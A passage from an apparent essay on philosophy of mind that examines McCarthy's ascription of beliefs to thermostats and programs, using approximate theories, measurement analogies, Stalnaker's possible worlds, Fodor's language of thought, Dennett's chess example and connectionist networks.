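He proposed instead that concepts like belief have meaning only within an approximate theory, and no more precision than that theory allows. Let T be a detailed theory with states s, and T′ an approximate theory with states s′. For the thermostat, T could be the physics of all its parts, and T′ the theory that gives it three states, three possible beliefs and a goal. McCarthy used atp(s,T′) to mean that T′ is applicable when the world is in state s, and corr(s,s′) to mean that s′ corresponds to s. Two formulas connect the theories:

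∀s (atp(s,T′) ⊃ ∃s′ corr(s,s′))

∀s ∀s′ (corr(s,s′) ⊃ f₁(s) = f₁′(s′))

Under the first formula, whenever the approximate theory applies, at least one of its states corresponds to the physical state. If someone drops the thermostat into a bucket of water, the theory may no longer apply, and the formula then doesn't guarantee a corresponding state. Under the second formula, the theories agree about certain quantities, such as which message goes to the furnace. The approximate theory may also contain functions with no counterpart in the detailed one, possibly including the function that gives the thermostat's beliefs. McCarthy thought that even when we can define a physical counterpart, the definition will often seem arbitrary, because people have only used the concept inside T′.

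McCarthy's main example came from skiing. It first appears in his 1975 sketch, *Definitions Relative to an Approximate Theory*, and again in the 1979 paper. A beginner falls, and one instructor says that he wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees. Another says he fell because he didn't put his weight on his downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first instructor was right. (In a 1986 version, the second is right.) But the film shows only what happened, and they were arguing about what would have happened if the beginner had skied differently.

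McCarthy (1986), in *Counterfactuals and Approximate Theories*, explained the agreement by describing a theory that the instructors might share. It treats a skier as a set of masses connected by joints. It doesn't predict how he will move his joints, but given those movements and the slope, it may imply that he could fall or that he won't, or it may leave the question open. The instructors can keep the slope and most of his movements as they were, suppose that he bends his knees, and work out the result. They don't have to find the possible world most like ours in which he bends his knees, as the theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis would require. McCarthy complained that those theories give a computer program no way of finding that world. He also argued that his own approach wasn't arbitrary, because the instructors had come to similar theories through different experiences. The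 answer also determines what the student should practise next.

The method works only if the theory has separate components, so that one can change while the others stay fixed. The answer depends on which components we hold fixed, as McCarthy illustrated with a point at x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3. If x were 7, and y and z stayed the same, the point's distance from the origin would be √(7² + 2² + 3²) = √62. If we instead describe the point by x, x + y and z, the values are 1, 3 and 3. Changing x to 7 while keeping the other two fixed then makes y equal to −4, so the distance becomes √(7² + 4² + 3²) = √74.

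Explanations by belief need this kind of structure. If the thermostat called for heat because it believed the temperature was 66 °F, it would not have called for heat had it believed the temperature was 72 °F. The richer predicate makes this easy to check because the reading and the dial setting are separate components. If we change the reading to 72 and leave the setting at 70, the thermostat no longer calls for heat. McCarthy wanted to define a deliberate action similarly, as an output that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different.

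The computer scientist Judea Pearl reviewed a later paper by Costello and McCarthy, *Useful Counterfactuals*, and asked where the components are supposed to come from. He found the skiing example too involved to extract a general method from it. He thought the things held fixed should be mechanisms that each determine one variable, and asked whether Costello and McCarthy agreed. They replied that their approach differed from his mainly in subject matter and presentation, and conceded that their theorem connecting the two didn't address where the components or mechanisms come from. That question remains open for skiing, but β helps to settle it for belief. McCarthy separated questions inside an approximate theory, which often have definite answers, from the question of whether to accept the theory. β is for judging whether to use a belief predicate, and once one is given, what the thermostat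 would have done with another belief is a question inside the theory.

### Lewis's detective and Putnam's hypothesis

Philosophers were defining mental terms by their place in a theory before 1979. F. P. Ramsey had proposed replacing a theory's special terms with variables, and David Lewis developed this into a method of definition in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). He explained it with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). A detective describes how three culprits, X, Y and Z, committed a murder. He could have said instead that there are three people who did all these things, and the story would explain just as much. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. Everyday psychology is a similar story about what causes beliefs, desires and pains,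 how they affect one another and what they lead people to do, and belief is whatever fits the part that belief has in that story.

In McCarthy's version, β is the story and B is the unknown culprit. If more than one set of suspects fits the story, "X" names nobody on Lewis's original proposal, whereas McCarthy's rule keeps whatever the solutions agree on. So if the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and also of Plum, Scarlett and Mustard, X is still Plum. The unknowns also differ, since Lewis was looking for states that play a causal role, while B pairs states with sentences of a language that the observer picks. Lewis (1974) came closer to this in a later discussion of interpretation, which distinguished a man's beliefs and desires as expressed in our language from the same attitudes as expressed in his own. B records only the former.

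McCarthy cited Hilary Putnam's *On Properties* (1970) as a precedent for β. Putnam is better known for suggesting that pain is a functional state, which is roughly a state that a system is in because of how its inputs, outputs and other states are organised. He offered this as an empirical hypothesis. As MIT's notes on *The Nature of Mental States* quote him, he was discussing "not what the concept of pain comes to, but what pain is". β is closer to an account of the concept of belief. An observer can use it to judge an ascription of belief, but it does not predict what she will find inside the machine.

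Anyone who defines a term this way must choose which assumptions to include. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argued that nothing seems to settle that choice. He thought this was usually harmless because the term picks out the same thing either way, though in some cases it doesn't and the definition needs refining. McCarthy's criteria for the thermostat include examples of both, since dropping the criterion about introspective beliefs would make no difference to B₁, while dropping economy would make B₂ as good as B₁.

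### Can the second-order definition be reduced?

Donald Davidson argued in 1973 that even if we knew every physical detail of an artificial man, we couldn't define his mental states in physical terms. McCarthy took the argument to show that mental states have no first-order structural definitions, but he didn't think it applied to second-order definitions.

Logicians already had the means to prove the theorem McCarthy hoped for, that some second-order definitions don't reduce to first-order ones. Suppose a machine has certain observations, and some sentences follow from others in one obvious step. Call a set of sentences closed if it contains the observations and everything that follows in one step from any of its members. The machine believes p if and only if p is in every closed set. This definition has the same form as McCarthy's rule, with "closed" in place of "reasonably good". It means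 that the machine believes p exactly when p can be reached from an observation in a finite number of steps. The theorem follows if no first-order formula φ(p) that mentions only observations and single steps is equivalent to this definition for every such machine.

1. Pick a name, c, for some sentence and write an endless list of statements: φ(c), c is not an observation, c is not one step from an observation, c is not two steps away, and so on.
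2. Any finite selection from the list can be true, since c could be at the end of a long enough chain of steps.
3. By the compactness theorem, a basic result about first-order logic, the whole list can then be true together.
4. In that case φ is true of c, but no finite number of steps leads to it. The sentences that one can reach form a closed set without c, so the machine doesn't believe c, and φ gives the wrong answer.

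This doesn't yet settle anything about belief, because McCarthy asked only that the beliefs include enough of their obvious consequences, and a richer vocabulary can change the result. With ordinary arithmetic, for example, we can code a chain of steps as a number and express in a first-order formula that a chain leads from an observation to p.

A theorem that the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved in 1953 limits the kind of result McCarthy wanted. Suppose a first-order theory fixes a predicate uniquely, so that once everything else is settled, only one way of applying the predicate satisfies the theory. Beth proved that the theory then yields an explicit definition of the predicate in terms of the theory's other vocabulary. McCarthy's paper doesn't mention this theorem, and applying it to β goes beyond anything he or Beth argued.

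If the criteria in β could be written as a first-order theory of B that allowed only one B for each machine and world, Beth's theorem would give a general first-order definition of belief, which McCarthy thought impossible. If he was right, β must either allow more than one B or go beyond first-order logic. As he stated it, β seems to do both. It goes beyond first-order logic because the economy criterion compares B with other predicates. The other six criteria might be expressible in first-order logic if someone made them precise, but they allow more than one B, since B₁ and B₂ satisfy them equally well.

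Beth's theorem also requires the predicate to be unique in every structure that satisfies the theory, including infinite ones, even though real machines are finite. Consider a turnstile counter that starts in its first state and moves to the next whenever someone enters. Two rules govern when it believes "An odd number of people have entered". It doesn't believe this in the first state, and each step reverses whether it does. These rules determine the belief in every state of a finite counter, but not of some infinite ones, where certain states can't be reached from the first in finitely many steps. Beth's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and no single first-order formula that mentions only the order of the states gives the right answer for finite counters of every length. For any one counter, we can list the second state, the fourth, the sixth and so on up to the end, which is an ad hoc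 definition of the kind McCarthy gave for a single thermostat.

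## What the outside sentences measure

An observer can report a thermostat's belief in English, French or logic, and nothing in the thermostat favours one over another. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers show different numbers for the same air, and the air contains neither number. The idea that belief reports work like reports of length, mass and temperature dates from the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), which lists Paul Churchland, Hartry Field, Robert Stalnaker, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson among the philosophers who first argued for it.

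### Pennies, grains and carats

Davidson worked out the comparison for weight in *What is Present to the Mind?* (1989). In the time of William I, a penny weighed as much as 32 grains of wheat, 20 pennies weighed an ounce and 12 ounces weighed a pound, so a pound weighed 7,680 grains. Comparisons like these can express everything we want to say about weight. The Koh-i-Noor diamond, for example, weighs about as much as 15⅓ of those pennies. Numbers make the comparisons easier to keep track of, so people say it weighs 109 carats, but the number 109 is not part of the diamond.

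Davidson thought that we use sentences to keep track of beliefs in the same way. Like Quine and McCarthy, he held that the believer need not know the sentence. Sebastian, for example, can believe that Naples is north of San Francisco without knowing a word of English.

Churchland had already compared belief reports with measurement in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979). Davidson argued that Churchland was wrong to treat a phrase like "109 carats" as an adverb modifying "weighs". On that reading, "weighs 109 carats" would describe a way of weighing and mention no number, and "believes that the temperature is 66 °F" would describe a way of believing. Davidson objected that speakers would have to learn each such phrase separately, as a single word, and that the phrases are unlimited because any declarative sentence can follow "believes that". He therefore kept the view that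 a belief report relates the believer to an object, but denied that this object has any role in the believer's psychology.

### What the scale adds

Numbers have properties that temperatures lack. Air at 20 °C is not twice as hot as air at 10 °C. In Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50. The ratio of 2 belongs to the Celsius scale. Comparisons of differences, however, survive the conversion. The steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are equal, and so are the steps from 50 to 68 °F and from 68 to 86 °F. Since F = (9/5)C + 32, for any four temperatures with F₃ ≠ F₄

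(F₁ − F₂)/(F₃ − F₄) = (C₁ − C₂)/(C₃ − C₄).

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit preserves the ratios between temperature differences, because the 32s cancel in the subtractions and the 9/5s cancel in the division. Changing the unit of weight only multiplies every number by a constant, so the ratios between the weights themselves also stay the same. As Davidson noted, anything that weighs twice as many grams as something else also weighs twice as many pounds.

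A scale can also leave something out. Temperatures do have ratios if we measure them from absolute zero (−273.15 °C), which makes the ratio of 20 °C to 10 °C about 1.04. Nobody could work this out from the Celsius numbers without knowing some physics.

### Converting "The room is too cold"

Translating a belief report into another L is like converting a measurement into other units. A Spanish observer might fill in the thermostat's table with "Hace demasiado frío en la habitación", literally "It makes too much cold in the room". The English sentence has five words and the Spanish one has six. "Room" is the subject in English but comes at the end in Spanish, and "cold" is an adjective in English but a noun in Spanish. These differences don't change what we learn about the thermostat from the table, so the word order and grammar belong only to L.

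Other features of the sentences stay the same when they are translated. No room is both too cold and OK, just as the thermostat is never in s₁ and s₂ at once. "OK" lies between "too cold" and "too hot", and a thermostat in a warming room passes through s₂ on its way from s₁ to s₃. With the dial at 70 °F, "The room is too cold" is true at 69 °F or below, the temperatures that normally put the thermostat into s₁.

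In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy attributed the internal structure of "The room is too cold" to our language rather than the thermostat's. That is right for the simple predicate, but less so for the richer one, which covers the reading and the dial setting. Its 82 sentences come from two frames, "The temperature is..." and "The temperature should be...", each with 41 possible numbers. The frame shows whether the sentence is about the reading or the setting, and the number gives its value. If we change "66" to "67" in the first frame, the new sentence fits a state that differs only in the reading. An observer could replace the sentences with 82 unrelated nicknames, but she would need a separate list of which nicknames go with neighbouring readings. Part of the sentence's structure therefore matches something in the thermostat, even though the thermostat contains no words.

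The concepts are harder to place. The word "room" describes where the thermostat hangs and what its furnace heats, both facts outside the thermostat. Davidson discussed a similar case for people, Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that it has another liquid, twater, in place of water, and nobody has yet detected the difference. Davidson has a molecule-for-molecule twin there. When each looks at a glass of the local liquid, Davidson believes that he sees water and his twin believes that he sees twater. The two belief reports differ because the twins' surroundings differ. Weight can also depend on surroundings, since an unchanged stone weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth.

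### What a measurement theory has to supply

People sometimes use numbers where there is little to measure. The philosopher Ted Sider's *measurement theory notes* point out that one thing can have twice as much mass as another, but nobody can literally be twice as witty as someone else. The basic idea of measurement theory is that numbers can represent a physical system when they share its structure. Showing this for weight takes three steps.

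1. Find relations that we can observe without numbers. On a balance, object a sinks against object b, or a and b together balance c.
2. Prove that numbers can mirror these relations. Each object gets a number w, so that w(a) is greater than w(b) exactly when a sinks against b, and the number for a and b together is w(a) + w(b). A mapping that preserves relations in this way is a homomorphism.
3. Prove how much choice remains. If w works, so does any positive multiple of it, and nothing else does. Ratios of weight are therefore the same in every unit.

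For the first step, Davidson proposed the relations of entailment and evidential support, which he thought hold between beliefs much as they do between sentences. But a balance shows which of two objects is heavier before anyone has assigned them numbers. If an observer can tell that one state "entails" another only by checking the sentences she has already assigned to them, the relations between the states are guaranteed to match those between the sentences, so she hasn't measured anything.

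She can avoid this problem with the thermostat. The three sentences exclude one another, as do the three states, so she gives each state exactly one sentence and uses each sentence once. That leaves six of the 512 possible tables. In a warming room s₂ comes between the other two states, so it must get "The room is OK". This leaves two tables, the obvious one and one that swaps hot and cold. To choose between them, she has to look at the temperatures that cause the states or at what the furnace does in response.

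Measurement theory has been most successful with the strength of people's beliefs. Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 that if a person's preferences among bets fit together in certain ways, we can assign numbers to her degrees of belief. But his method takes the propositions as given, so it can measure how confident she is that it will rain without explaining why one of her states is about rain.

Matthews's book *The Measure of Mind* develops a measurement account of belief and rejects the view that having a belief means having an explicit inner representation that plays a particular causal or computational role. It also discusses homomorphisms and "representational artifacts". The ratio of 2 in the Celsius example would be one such artifact. Still, nobody seems to have found a counterpart of the balance for beliefs in general, with a proof of which changes of sentence are harmless. Until someone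 does, the comparison with measurement explains how belief reports could work without sentences in the believer, but observers can't use it to choose their sentences.

### Can one belief have two propositions?

Some philosophers hoped the comparison with temperature would explain how beliefs can cause actions. This is puzzling if believing something is a relation to a proposition, and propositions are abstract objects with no location. Temperature seems to show that the puzzle is an illusion. Air at 80 degrees can expand a metal strip, even though the number 80 is abstract and plays no part in causing the expansion.

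Crane (1992), in *Numbers and Propositions*, defended an objection that he had raised two years earlier. A bag of sugar weighs 1 kilogram, or about 2.2 pounds. The choice of unit is arbitrary and doesn't change the weight, so the number is not part of what makes the weight what it is. But if we relate a person to a different proposition, we ascribe a different belief to her, so the proposition seems to be part of what makes the belief the one it is.

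Joseph Melia replied that one belief can be related to different propositions. On one theory, the proposition that a bears relation R to b is an ordered list of those three things. The lists ⟨a, R, b⟩ and ⟨R, a, b⟩ are different abstract objects, but it doesn't matter which we choose. On another theory, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, and we could instead use a function that marks which worlds are in the set.

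Crane accepted the examples but didn't think they helped. Both lists represent the world as being the same way and are true in the same circumstances, so they play the same role. Choosing between them is like choosing which sets to build the number 3 from. Even after making that choice, we still have to choose a unit, such as pounds or kilograms, to state a weight. Crane argued that belief involves no further choice of this kind.

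This is not much of a problem for B(s,p), because p is a sentence, and Crane himself agreed that we can classify one belief by an Italian sentence or a German one. We can keep the comparison by matching the sentence with the number and the proposition with the weight. "1 kilogram" and "2.2 pounds" describe the same weight, just as "La neve è bianca" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so we would expect the proposition to stay fixed when the sentence changes. But the comparison then no longer shows that propositions are a mere convenience, and the puzzle about causes remains. Davidson would have rejected Crane's premise, because Davidson also accepted indeterminacy, the view that quite different sets of sentences can capture someone's thoughts equally well.

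### Sets of possible worlds

If word order and grammar belong only to L, one could try to describe beliefs without them, as Stalnaker did in *Inquiry* (1984). A possible world is a complete way things could have been. Stalnaker identified a proposition with a function that assigns truth or falsity to each possible world, which amounts to the set of worlds where the proposition is true. "The room is too cold" and its Spanish translation pick out the same set.

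Stanley's *“Assertion” and Intentionality* explains how Stalnaker connected these sets with physical states. On his account, a believer under optimal conditions is in the state of believing that p only if p is true, and because it is true. The state also disposes the believer to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if p and its other beliefs were true. The thermostat's s₁ fits this account well. When no candle or ice cube is near the sensor, s₁ occurs only in a cold room, and the call for heat would achieve the thermostat's goal if the room were too cold. Neither condition requires sentences inside the thermostat, and Stalnaker wanted an account that did not depend on a language of thought.

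The method also removes some differences between belief predicates. The negations that B₃ adds to B₁ exclude no further worlds, since a room that is too cold can't also be too hot or OK, so the difference between B₁ and B₃ comes from the scale. The Waterloo belief that B₂ adds excludes the worlds where Napoleon won, so B₂ really does differ from B₁.

But the method removes too much. A necessary truth is true in every possible world, so all necessary truths are one proposition. As Stanley put it, there is then only one mathematical truth, and everyone knows it because everyone knows that 0 = 0. The method also implies that one believes everything that follows from one's beliefs, so a thermostat that believes the room is too cold would also believe that 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13. McCarthy asked only that a believer believe enough of the obvious consequences.

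This may be harmless for the thermostat, because we learn nothing about its state from such a belief. It matters for a program searching for the factors of 1,001. The program's state changes when it finds them, and an observer would like to report the change as a new belief. But on Stalnaker's account, the program believed all along that 1,001 = 7 × 11 × 13.

Names cause a similar problem. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus. On the view Stalnaker held, a name contributes only the thing it names, so "Hesperus is seen in the morning sky" and "Phosphorus is seen in the morning sky" express the same proposition. Yet it seems that someone could believe that Phosphorus is seen in the morning sky without believing that Hesperus is.

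Stalnaker thought his account of what makes a state a belief supported treating such propositions as identical, so he looked for another explanation of the examples. In his paper "Assertion" he pointed out that someone who hears "You are a fool" might not know whether he is a fool, or might not know who "you" refers to. Someone puzzled about Phosphorus may likewise be unsure what the name refers to. Stalnaker gave a related answer for mathematics, on which the student learns what a sentence expresses, but Stanley found this answer unconvincing. Such explanations also apply only to believers that use words or symbols, so they don't cover simple thermostats.

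### "Too cold" and "69 °F or below"

With the dial at 70 °F, "The room is too cold" and "The room is at 69 °F or below" fit the same state of the thermostat. Suppose an observer puts the temperature version in her table, with "The room is at 71 °F or above" for s₃, and someone then turns the dial down to 55 °F in a room at 66 °F. The thermostat goes into s₃, and she has to say that it falsely believes the room is at 71 °F or above, although its sensor is working properly. If she had used "too cold" and "too hot", relative to the dial setting, its belief would be true.

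While the dial stays at 70, the belief that the room is too cold explains the call for heat, given the goal that the room should be OK. The belief that the room is at 69 °F or below explains the call only if the thermostat also believes that 69 °F is too cold.

Possible worlds can distinguish this pair, because in some worlds the household likes its rooms at 60 °F and a room at 66 °F isn't too cold. They can't distinguish "The room is at 69 °F or below" from "The room is at 20⁵⁄₉ °C or below", since these are true in exactly the same worlds. The thermostat has no state that fits one but not the other, so an observer can use either. But a program that answers questions about the room might reply "yes" when asked about 69 °F and "I don't know" when asked about 20⁵⁄₉ °C. To predict its answers, the observer has to distinguish the two sentences. The program probably answers this way because it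 has the Fahrenheit figure in its memory and no rule for converting it.

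## Whether a belief must be stored as a sentence

McCarthy let an observer ascribe the belief "The room is too cold" to a thermostat without supposing that the thermostat stored that sentence or any other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, by contrast, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thinking consists of operations on sentences in an inner language, which philosophers often call Mentalese. If he was right, ascribing a belief to a person is a guess about the sentences in her head, and a simple thermostat has beliefs only as a figure of speech.

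According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the core of the hypothesis is that a person believes that P if and only if she has a mental representation that means P and stands in a certain psychological relation to it. If she stood in a different relation to the same representation, she might desire that P instead. The hypothesis adds that these representations have parts that combine as words do in a sentence. A belief is explicitly stored if the system holds it as a separate item that has this structure and that its processes can read, and implicit if the system has the belief without such an item.

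### Fodor's premises

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor originally argued that the only plausible psychological models of the time presupposed inner sentences. He and his collaborators later argued from particular features of thought, using four main premises.

1. Beliefs cause actions, and they do so because of their content.
2. Thought is productive, meaning that there is no limit to the number of different thoughts a person could have.
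3. Thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think certain thoughts can also think others made from the same parts.
4. Sentence-like structure inside the thinker is the best explanation of all this.

Sydney goes to the fridge because she believes there is beer in it. She would not have gone if she had believed it held only milk, which suggests that the content of her belief matters. An inner sentence could explain this, because a computer can respond to a symbol's shape, and a designer can make the shapes match the meanings. But then the shape causes the behaviour, rather than the meaning. Davidson and his twin have the same inner symbols moving the same muscles, although one has a belief about water and the other about twater. Figdor notes that nearly everyone who writes on this problem, including Fodor, denies or doubts that such content, which depends on the thinker's surroundings,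 can have causal power in a mind that works like a classical computer. Fodor therefore needs a weaker premise, that the causes and effects of inner symbols correspond to their meanings.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, questioned whether explanations by belief need inner sentences. He imagined Martians who can predict, from physics alone, every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have affected the market in the same way. Beliefs and desires describe this pattern in behaviour. Whether the brain also contains a pattern whose parts match the parts of the sentences we use to ascribe beliefs is a separate empirical question, so one can doubt that it does and still accept the pattern in behaviour.

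The productivity argument is that a finite brain can't store a separate item for every thought it might have. With 100 names and 20 verbs, there are 200,000 sentences of the form "John loves Mary". Adding "John thinks that", or the same phrase with another name, to the front of each gives 20 million more. A thinker who combines parts needs to store only the words and some rules. These finite numbers are large enough to need explaining, even if, as one objection goes, nobody lives long enough to have unlimited thoughts and the premise describes an idealised person. Dennett found this the best reason to take inner sentences seriously, since human language is the only model we have of such an extendable system. He summarised the argument as "what else could it be?" and expected some version of the hypothesis to prove correct, but noted that every model of an inner language so far had run into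 its own explosion of combinations.

*Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* sets out the argument from systematicity, which doesn't assume that we can have an unlimited number of thoughts. Someone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because the two sentences have the same parts. To understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it expresses, so the capacity for thought must be systematic too, and thoughts must have parts for the same reason. This argument starts from language, so it doesn't show whether a creature without language has systematic thoughts.

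It is also questionable whether sentences best explain systematicity, because other structures can be systematic. A thermostat that can read 66 °F with its dial at 70 can also read 70 °F with its dial at 66. This is because the sensor and the dial vary separately, though we wouldn't call them a language. Fodor's defenders can answer that "Mary" is the same part in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", while the sensor can't serve as the dial. That is a real difference, but to rely on it they need evidence that the thinker's parts can change roles, not just that the thinker has parts.

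### The queen and the chairs

Dennett's best-known counterexample comes from a review of Fodor's book. The designer of one chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent who heard it could plan to chase the queen around the board. But the rival program contained no statement, in any notation, that the queen should come out early.

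Suppose a chess program scores a position higher when its pieces attack more squares. From the middle of an empty board, a queen attacks 27 squares, a rook 14, a bishop 13 and a knight 8. Bringing the queen into the open often raises the score, so the program often does it. Its code has a rule for counting attacked squares but none about when to move the queen.

Beliefs that nobody has ever thought about raise a different problem. A woman in her kitchen believes that the room contains fewer than 100 chairs, fewer than 101, fewer than 102, and so on. She can't have stored infinitely many beliefs separately. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored sentences can say that she stores a few facts about the kitchen and works out the rest when asked. But she doesn't already believe everything she could work out, as the example of the factors of 1,001 showed, so implicit beliefs have to be limited to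 those that follow easily. McCarthy needed the same vague limit when he asked for "obvious" consequences. This answer also fails to explain the queen example, because "I should get my queen out early" doesn't follow from any sentence the program stores.

Dennett suspected that language makes the idea that beliefs are stored as sentences look more plausible than it is. He imagined a customer who orders baked beans and is asked by the waiter how many he wants. The customer has no number in mind, but if he has to give one, he acquires a much more exact desire than he had before. Conversation similarly forces people to put vague convictions into exact words. Some of their beliefs are then about particular sentences, but Dennett thought these were special cases and a poor guide to other beliefs.

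### Carroll's regress

In a short dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Suppose a climate controller similarly stores two sentences, "If Grandpa is home, the house should be at 75 °F" and "Grandpa is home", without concluding that the house should be at 75 °F. Its designer wants it to draw that conclusion and insists that it store every principle it relies on, so he adds a third sentence, "If the first two sentences are true, the house should be at 75 °F". The controller now needs a principle for getting from three sentences to the conclusion, so he adds a fourth sentence about the first three. Even after a million such additions, the controller would not have drawn the conclusion.

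The controller lacks a mechanism that finds "if p then q" and p in memory and adds q, a step logicians call modus ponens. The controller has to carry out at least one rule of this kind directly, rather than read it from memory as another sentence.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy distinguished between believing the laws of logic and merely using them. To believe modus ponens, a program would need a language for making statements about sentences, and some principle connecting those statements with its own reasoning. Many programs of the time used modus ponens but couldn't reason about their own ability to use new facts. If McCarthy was right, Carroll's regress shows that a thinker must follow some rules without storing them as premises, but doesn't settle whether it must store its beliefs.

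The chess program might then be using a rule about its queen without believing it. McCarthy would have had some sympathy with this view. He thought that the programs in an earlier paper of Dennett's had beliefs about particular positions but almost no general beliefs about chess, and that this explained many of their weaknesses. No program at the time could represent the thought that Black has a backward pawn and White might cramp Black's position by putting pressure on it. An observer who can see how the program scores each position can explain its moves with beliefs like "This position is better than that one", and economy is a reason not to add a belief about the queen. An opponent who can't see the scores can't ascribe those beliefs, so for her the single belief about the queen is both economical and useful.

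### Fodor's core cases

Fodor replied to Dennett in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by narrowing his own claim. He held that explicit storage is necessary only in the core cases, where having a thought is a step in a mental process that leads to another thought or an action. Dennett's chess program never consults a rule about its queen, so it doesn't need to contain one. It does work through possible positions, and it has to represent those explicitly. Fodor could treat modus ponens in the same way. The rule may be built into how a system thinks, but the system must explicitly represent the thoughts to which it applies the rule.

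This reply handles the counterexamples by allowing exceptions to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's condition, which covers every belief. Fodor keeps the principle that a belief can cause something through its content only if the thinker explicitly represents that content. He must also explain the exceptions, because people do say truly that the program thinks it should get its queen out. An observer using B(s,p) can say that the exceptions and the core cases are alike in that a good belief predicate ascribes both. Whether human thinking contains core cases of Fodor's kind then depends on how human memory works.

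### A memory with no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, described a kind of memory that would contain no stored sentences. Their example was a small neural network, a set of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths. It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units between input and output, and 1 output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 connection strengths, or weights. Each hidden or output unit also has a bias, a number that it adds to its input, so 73 numbers contain everything the network has learned.

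They trained this network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions about dogs, cats and fish, of which 10 were true and 6 false. Each proposition had a code of 16 ones and zeros. "Dogs have fur", for example, was 11000011 00001111, with the first half standing for dogs and the second for fur. A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training.

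Ramsey and colleagues compared this with ordinary assumptions about beliefs. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We also assume that Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues called these assumptions propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are separate states with meanings, and that each can have an effect on one occasion and none on another.

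Older models of memory fit these assumptions. In one popular design, a network of labelled nodes, each proposition has its own node, which one can delete without changing the others. In Network A, many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each helps encode many propositions. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the representation of "Dogs have fur" helped to produce the answer about cats.

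Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The two networks had many differences throughout, and no single difference was the new belief. The networks also shared no feature, describable in terms of weights and units, that could be identified with believing that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we ordinarily conceive them don't exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, doesn't exist. They didn't claim that memory does work like this, and they pointed out that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the same argument to reject such models.

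### Replies to the 1990 argument

Some critics looked for the missing beliefs in the activity of the hidden units. When Network A received "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each proposition produces its own set of values. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these values last only while the network is processing the proposition, whereas a person keeps many beliefs for years.

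Other critics proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce those values when it receives the proposition. On this view the network has many beliefs at once, but the dispositions share many of the same weights and biases. There is then no clear sense in which one could be active in an inference while another was not, as we assumed was possible for the beliefs about the hotel and the train. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that the discovery of a hidden code with a separate item for each proposition would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to find one.

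Another response is to deny that ordinary talk of belief assumes so much. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan compares beliefs with furniture. Nothing in quantum physics looks like a table, but it doesn't follow that there are no tables. Bogdan argues that everyday psychology is a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, and that it doesn't assume any particular design of the mind. This view seems right about most uses of the word "belief". When Henry's wife says he has forgotten where the keys are, she wants someone to tell him. The view is less convincing in Clouseau's case, because people do argue about which of someone's beliefs led him to a conclusion, and courts sometimes have to decide.

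McCarthy's method is easy to apply to these networks. An observer can let s be the 73 numbers, let L contain "Dogs have fur" and the other sentences, and make B(s,p) true when the network accepts p. If Network A doesn't accept "Fish have eggs", Bel(s) differs between the networks by at least that sentence, even though no single weight accounts for the difference. The table records what each network believes but not where the beliefs are stored. But the networks only give answers, so the observer has little behaviour to explain by these beliefs, and a sceptic could say that "accepts" would serve as well as "believes".

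### Dispositions and maps

On dispositional accounts, it is a mistake to look for an inner item, because to believe something is to be ready to act and react in certain ways. Eric Schwitzgebel defended a broad version in 2002. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises it as the view that a believer is disposed to behave in certain ways, to think in certain ways, and to have certain conscious experiences. Someone who believes that the keys are in the refrigerator will tend to look there, to conclude that they aren't in her pocket, and to feel surprised if the refrigerator is empty.

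Schwitzgebel's account handles mixed cases well. Ramsey and colleagues remark that a man can believe for a long time that his keys are in the refrigerator and still keep searching the bedroom. On their picture of everyday psychology, he has the belief but fails to use it. Schwitzgebel can say that the man has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether he believes it. A thermostat has a few of the right behavioural dispositions and, as far as anyone knows, no experiences, so on Schwitzgebel's account it could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that the account should include experiences, because they know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that including them explains more.

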